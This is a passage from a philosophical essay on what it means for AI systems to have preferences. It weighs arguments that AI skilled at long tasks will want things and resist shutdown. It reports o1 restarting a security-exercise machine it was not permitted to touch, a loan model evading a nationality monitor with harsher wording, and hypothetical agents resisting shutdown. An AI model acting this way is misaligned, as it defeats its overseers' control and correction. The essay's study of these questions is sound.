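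The studies also used different outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues left out any that differed only in quantity, such as sums of money, and instead varied how good things were. When Zhou and Ackerman varied the number of people or animals saved, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number. It is easier to tell that 60 is more than 2 than that one description of a friendship is slightly better than another. Fitting utilities also smooths out small reversals, which the seven-step test counts.

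The studies also differ in the range of models they tested. Mazeika and colleagues included some with a billion parameters or fewer, which may not answer such questions reliably, so part of their trend could come from models learning to handle the format. The utilities of Zhou and Ackerman's smallest model, which has 9 billion parameters, predicted 93.6 per cent of its choices.

Wang and colleagues' finding that more capable models produce fewer circles depends partly on the order of the options. They showed the options in a random order and counted circles in the raw choices, so a model that always picked the first option would produce circles in about a quarter of triples, as would one that chose at random. When they left out the models most biased by order, the link weakened for the questions and was no longer distinguishable from chance for the work tasks. They prefer to keep these models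 in, because choices that depend on order are incoherent whatever the cause. That is right for describing how models behave, but the results without the biased models are more informative about whether capable models have more orderly preferences, and those results are much less clear.

Language models with at least a few billion parameters seem able to rank many outcomes consistently enough that the rankings predict most of their choices. Nobody seems to have shown that these rankings keep getting more consistent as models become more capable. The most capable models that Wang and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, and later models may differ.

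### How the four views read the results

Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, so they adopt the view that preferences are patterns in choice. On this view, a model has a preference if it picks the same option in both orders and in several wordings. Zhou and Ackerman's result undermines this view only if we count writing a better essay as an option the model turned down. Even then, a defender could say, as with Tony's pizza, that a model's choices depend on its beliefs, including whether it believes in the sponsor.

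If preferences are what a system steers toward, there is less reason to say the models have them. The models had a way to make their favoured outcomes more likely, at least according to the prompt, and they made no detectable use of it. Picking the same letter a thousand times isn't steering, because there is no obstacle to overcome. The aversion to tedium is closer to steering, since models avoided several different tedious tasks at many lengths, but they always did so by choosing between two options.

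On the interpretive view, we should attribute to a model the desires that best predict everything it does. Attributing a desire to save pandas helps us predict its answers to questions about pandas, but not the quality of its essays. A better interpretation may be that the model wants to answer each question as a thoughtful assistant would and to do the writing it is asked to do. This fits both the orderly rankings and the effect of a plain appeal to do well. It is also simpler, because it doesn't require a separate desire for each outcome, although we would still need the fitted utilities to predict particular answers.

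Functionalists want to know what inside the model produces its choices. Mazeika and colleagues predicted utilities from models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. Gilg and colleagues changed such activity in Gemma, which changed the tasks it chose. Zhou and Ackerman's result suggests that states like these have a narrower role than human desires, which combine with beliefs about how to get something and lead people to work for it. However, they examined only what the models wrote. A more direct test would be to strengthen the internal state that makes a model choose an outcome, tell the model that good work will bring about that outcome, and see whether its work improves.

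## Which definition can support claims about AI goals

A person who hears that an AI has preferences may conclude that it will fight to keep running. She would conclude nothing of the kind about a thermostat, although thermostats have preferences too on the weakest definitions. The worry is that an argument can show that an AI has preferences in a weak sense that covers thermostats, then draw a conclusion that needs a stronger sense. Here is an argument with this structure:

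1. An AI that completes long tasks keeps heading for a target when obstacles get in its way.
2. Anything that keeps heading for a target despite obstacles wants that target.
3. So an AI that completes long tasks wants something.
4. Anything that wants something will try to stop people from switching it off, since it can't get what it wants once it is off.
5. So an AI that completes long tasks will try to stop people from switching it off.

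If wanting is only what premise 2 describes, a thermostat in a draught wants a steady temperature. Premise 4 is then false, because a thermostat does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. We could make premise 4 true by reserving "wants" for things that have plans and recognize shutdown as a threat to those plans. But then premise 2 is false, because the thermostat fits its description without having plans. The argument needs one meaning of "wants" that makes both premises true.

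In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) finds a similar gap in the argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk. People expect such AI to be goal-directed because goal-directed systems are useful, because training may produce them by accident, and because coherence arguments suggest that weak goals grow stronger. Grace objects that these reasons may not support the kind of goal-directedness that would make an AI try to control the universe.

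### From long tasks to wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares replied to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that these were more or less the same fact. Nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong in a long project, and a system that switched to a new target at every setback would rarely finish. A system that does finish must therefore be good at noticing obstacles and getting back on course, which already counts as wanting in Soares's behavioural sense.

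He also claims that the system's target may differ from the one its developers trained it for, just as humans use birth control even though evolution selected them for reproducing. And he claims that a system skilled at removing obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

The claim about shutdown doesn't follow from the definition, because a system can overcome many kinds of obstacle but not others, as the thermostat coped with draughts but not with a candle. An AI agent that finds another way when a file is missing may still stop at once when an engineer tells it to. How it handles missing files is good evidence of how it would handle engineers only if it represents both as obstacles to its target and has no separate reason to give way to engineers.

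Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Soares's post that language models can already get around obstacles when someone asks them to. A user can ask which action would produce the most of X, report what went wrong, and ask again. If she then asks about Y, the model may help with Y just as readily. It is good at working out which actions lead to which results, but this doesn't show that it wants X. Christiano thinks arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, but this user controls that by changing the prompt. He calls it a sleight of hand to define wanting so that any system that completes a long task wants to complete it, and then argue that an AI that wants something will undermine its safety tests.

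Another commenter posed a dilemma about chess programs, one of Soares's own examples. A chess program plans well, but if its opponent flips over the board, it does nothing. If the program counts as wanting to win, then knowing that an AI wants something does little to help us predict how it will act in the world, and if it doesn't count, then an AI can make long plans without wanting anything. Soares could reply that the program does want checkmate but can't detect that the board has been flipped, and that a system able to detect and affect much more would behave differently. But then much more of the danger comes from what the system knows and can do than from the fact that it wants something.

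Soares's side can answer Christiano with an earlier comment by Soares, which one of the participants quoted. He argued that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. A plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result, and someone would have to interpret each result before it happened. Even in chess, nobody could list in advance a move for every possible reply. So a useful adviser has to keep taking in results and revising the plan, which is much of what an agent does.

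Critics replied that a person can ask the AI for the next step each time. One critic imagined an AI working on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. Training on these ratings might produce an AI that wants each hour's work to look good to the rater but doesn't care whether the project succeeds. Soares is right that something has to keep track of the target for six months, but the rater could do that instead of the AI.

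### The model and the system around it

In a language agent, like the party host in Smallville, the program around the model could also keep track of the target. One commenter, trying to state the case for Soares's side, suggested that the model alone may have no preferences about the outside world, even though the model and the program together may form a system that pursues a target past every obstacle. Harder problems create pressure to let such a system handle more by itself, so a dangerous one could appear without anyone training a network that has goals. The commenter thought there were good ways to avoid this.

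So Christiano's observation about the model shows where the larger system's target comes from, but not that the system is safe. Another participant pointed out that people had built the programs surrounding the language models of the time, understood how those programs worked, and could read the agents' goals in the models' written reasoning, which made hidden goals unlikely. He added that this might change if an agent's skill came mostly from reinforcement learning.

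Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a want people can see and control is still a want. He proposed settling whether skill at long tasks goes with wanting before arguing about whether the wants will be transparent and controllable. This avoids confusing different senses of "want", but then skill at long tasks isn't enough to show that an AI will resist its makers.

Another critic asked Soares for predictions that would distinguish his theory from its rivals, and offered two of his own. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that blinded judges would prefer, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookstore. If an AI could do this, he was 85 per cent confident that one about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could. Someone replied that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and that this was almost the whole disagreement. The critic suggested polling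 researchers on how much a system seemed to want things, but their answers would depend on their definitions as well as on the system.

A better test might be to give an agent a day-long task and cancel it halfway through. If the agent's target comes only from its instructions, it should stop as readily as it started. If it has acquired a lasting want, it might sometimes finish the cancelled work or try to get the decision reversed. Stopping would be weaker evidence than carrying on, because an agent that recognized the test could have other reasons to stop.

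### What Yudkowsky and Soares say now

AI agents have since learned to complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If Soares was right, they should also want things more than they did before. He and Yudkowsky make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they keep the behavioural definition in *Resources for Chapter 3*, in the book's online supplement. Another page of the supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, attributes "wantlike" behaviour to amoebas and thermostats, but not to rocks.

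Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence includes an incident with OpenAI's model o1, which they discuss in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* During a computer-security exercise, the machine that o1 was supposed to break into wasn't running, and o1 found an unintended way to start it and get the answer. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that this kind of drive comes automatically with skill.

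The incident supports a link between general skill and persistence. But o1 was pursuing the target in its instructions, so Christiano's description fits it too. The way it pursued that target should worry people, because nobody had told it that it could tamper with the exercise. Still, tampering without permission falls short of working against the people running the exercise.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book posted on a computational complexity blog, grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions reasoning about AI as though it had agency and preferences. That reasoning is harmless if "preferences" means only what the supplement defines. But that definition includes thermostats, so any argument that an AI is more dangerous than a thermostat needs further premises about the AI's skill, its reach and what it wants.

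### A classifier that leans one way

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) separates these premises explicitly. It defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal, when nothing beforehand favoured either. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and someone could have built one that prefers losing.

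Bengio and colleagues' contrasting example is a classifier that takes a scan and reports a probability *q* that it shows a tumour. In training it scores log *q* if there is a tumour and log(1 − *q*) if there isn't. If 40 per cent of scans like this one show tumours, its average score is 0.4 log *q* + 0.6 log(1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* is 0.4, so the classifier scores best by reporting what the evidence supports. If its developers count tumours double, the sum becomes 0.8 log *q* + 0.6 log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier skewed in this way has a preference and the unweighted one doesn't.

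They apply the same distinction to language models. A model trained only to match the distribution of human text has no goals, but it usually acquires some when developers train it further to follow instructions and please raters. Even without that training, a surrounding program can supply goals by writing them into the prompt.

On this definition a thermostat plausibly has a goal, since it favours 20 degrees over 15 and someone could have set it the other way. This doesn't weaken Bengio and colleagues' argument about risk, because they think a dangerous agent also needs intelligence and a wide range of possible actions. They propose a "Scientist AI" that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. They accept that a user could turn even this system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it.

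The classifier is an awkward example, though, because the definition is about outcomes in the environment. A program that is biased toward reporting tumours favours an answer, not a world with more tumours. If we count the answer itself as an outcome, we face the problem MacDermott and colleagues acknowledged, that any deterministic system looks perfectly goal-directed toward its own outputs.

### Resisting interference

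An AI's preferences give it a reason to resist a shutdown only if they concern something that would happen afterwards and the AI can tell that the shutdown would prevent it. It will resist only if that reason outweighs its reasons to comply. Suppose an agent is halfway through a report when someone orders it to stop. Finishing has a utility of 10, and the agent would have a 90 per cent chance of finishing if it ignored the order, so ignoring the order has an expected utility of 9. The agent will stop if it assigns a utility of 12 to obeying such orders and carry on if it assigns 5, even though it wants to finish the report equally in both cases.

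A later review of Soares's post, published below it, lists three ways to accept his point about wanting and avoid his conclusion. First, an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Second, developers might be able to make an AI want to finish long tasks without this making turning against people look attractive to it in unfamiliar situations. Third, they could decline to build AI that carries out long tasks by itself. The reviewer grants that each approach has many difficulties.

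An agent can want something strongly without trying to preserve that want. One commenter on the post said that many of her own goals form and dissolve without any attempt to protect them. She compared them to a pie business that opens while apple pies are profitable and closes when they aren't. Someone else replied that a pie-maker does have goals that last, such as money and status. If both are right, knowing how attached an agent is to its current task does little to help us predict whether it will resist interference. We need to know whether it has any lasting goals behind the task.

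*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues that AI systems have no animal-like drive to keep themselves going, because developers select them for task performance, not survival. This is a good reason not to assume such a drive. But an agent without one could still avoid being switched off in order to finish the report, which is enough for Soares's argument.

### Predicting what it will do in new situations

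Predicting an AI's behavior requires a description of its preferences that still holds when circumstances change, whether or not the AI feels anything or contains a number for each outcome. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted to language models, for example, predicted more choices of the same kind but not the models' effort.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) mentions another case. Developers train most language models to refuse certain requests, but some models reason about whether a request is harmful and others have only learned to react to a cue. Both kinds would refuse to help someone poison a neighbour. If someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program, a model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse, and a model that weighs up the harm will answer. Anyone who describes both as preferring not to cause harm will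 wrongly expect the first model to answer too.

Soares relies on the same point when people tell him that chatbots seem friendly. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked why systems that mostly seem to be trying to help shouldn't give us hope, Soares answered with the comparison to human evolution. The comparison shows that helpfulness could be to an AI what having descendants was to early humans, and so could disappear in circumstances nobody has tested. The same uncertainty limits Soares's own predictions, since someone who doesn't know what an AI will prefer in new circumstances can't be sure that its preferences will be hostile to ours.

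### Deceiving someone

Smith and colleagues say that a system deceives strategically when it systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This requires a preference for the outcome and some grasp of how another's beliefs affect it. Much deceptive behaviour involves neither. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect doing anything. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog that whines at the door, then goes out and plays, may have been trying to make its owner think it needed the toilet, or may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

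Smith and colleagues discuss a loan-assessment model that shows how hard this question can be to answer for AI. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. They think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say that confirming this would take further investigation.

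Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one test, a prompt told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, so it may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. In another test, a prompt told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, and testers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was sincerely mistaken and its claim was not deceptive.

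They give three reasons why it is harder to attribute goals and beliefs to language models than to animals:

- We can usually guess what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. We can then work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model we are often unsure of both.
- A model's beliefs depend far more on context. An experimenter who changes the prompt to test a belief may change the belief, or start a role-play.
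- An animal's actions can give it away, but a model that only converses has no actions apart from what it says. If it contradicts itself, we can't tell from its behaviour which statement it believes.

The last difficulty is smaller for agents that write code or use other software, because their actions can contradict their statements. Smith and colleagues also accept a model's written reasoning as evidence when it plainly states an intention to deceive. They don't expect such reasoning to be enough in future, since more capable models might plan a deception without writing it down.

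### Benefit and harm

Whether switching off an AI would harm it depends on what makes things go well or badly for anyone. If only pleasure and suffering matter, an AI that feels nothing can't be harmed, whatever it prefers. If getting what one wants matters in itself, an AI may not need feelings to be harmed, but some wants still seem too weak to count. Heathwood doubted that turning on radios did Quinn's man any good. Similarly, the twitching robot always maximizes the utility function we wrote for it, but nobody thinks this makes its life perfect.

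Whether an agent can be harmed is largely a separate question from how well it pursues goals. An agent might resist a shutdown to finish a report, yet lose nothing that matters to it if the shutdown succeeds. A newborn baby can't plan to resist or deceive anyone, but it can suffer. So evidence that AI agents pursue goals skilfully doesn't show that we can harm them, and doubts about whether machines feel are no reason to expect them to be easy to control.

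The table sets out what each claim needs:

| Claim about an AI | Preference the claim needs | A preference too weak for it |
|---|---|---|
| It will resist interference | One about what happens afterwards, strong enough to outweigh reasons to give way | A thermostat's setting |
| We can predict what it will do in new situations | One that stays the same when circumstances and wording change | A ranking that fits answers to one kind of question |
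| It is deceiving someone | One for an outcome that it tries to bring about through that person's false belief | A habit of giving wrong answers |
| We can benefit or harm it | One that matters to how well things go for it, perhaps because it involves feeling | A utility of 1 for whatever it does |

### Is any of the four views neutral?

A definition can be neutral support for one of these claims but biased support for another, because it may already contain the second claim's conclusion.

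If preferences are patterns in choice, a chooser can have them whatever it is made of. In practice, though, this definition favours systems that can answer questions. A language model can rank 500 outcomes by replying "A" or "B", while a mink can rank only what researchers put behind its doors. If we treat the replies as choices, the model will seem to have far more preferences than the mink before anyone has checked whether it would act on them. We can reduce this bias by counting only choices that take effect, as Wang and colleagues did by making their models start on the tasks they picked. The definition is then reasonably neutral, but it supports predictions only about choices that resemble those already observed.

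The steering view needs no answers in words, so it can be applied more equally to minks and AI models. The difficulty is choosing which obstacles a system must overcome before we say that it wants something. If we include attempts to switch it off, then it is true by definition that an AI with wants will resist them, and we no longer know whether any AI has wants. If we leave them out, we can find out that an AI wants something, but not whether it will resist being switched off. Someone who uses this view fairly will name the obstacles in advance and test resistance separately.

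The interpretive view has a less obvious bias. Dennett's method starts by assuming that people want survival, food and comfort, and with a similar guess that animals want to feed and flee. Anyone who starts the same way with an AI has assumed that it wants to survive, and so will predict that it resists being switched off. Assuming that it only wants to help leads to the opposite prediction. An observer can avoid both biases by considering both hypotheses and looking for situations in which they predict different behavior. This matters more for language models than for animals, because we know so little else about what the models want.

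Functionalism is neutral about what a system is made of, but whether a system counts as having preferences depends on how strictly we define the role a preference plays. When the claim is that a system resists shutdown or deceives someone, we can take the role from the claim. We can ask whether the system has an internal state that represents what will happen after a shutdown, or what another party believes, and whether changing that state would change what the system does. People who disagree about whether the system "really" has preferences can still agree on how to look for such a state in a mink, a committee or a language model. We can't do this for claims about benefit and harm, because people who disagree about whether a machine's wants matter to its welfare also disagree about which role a state would have to play, or whether playing any role would be enough.
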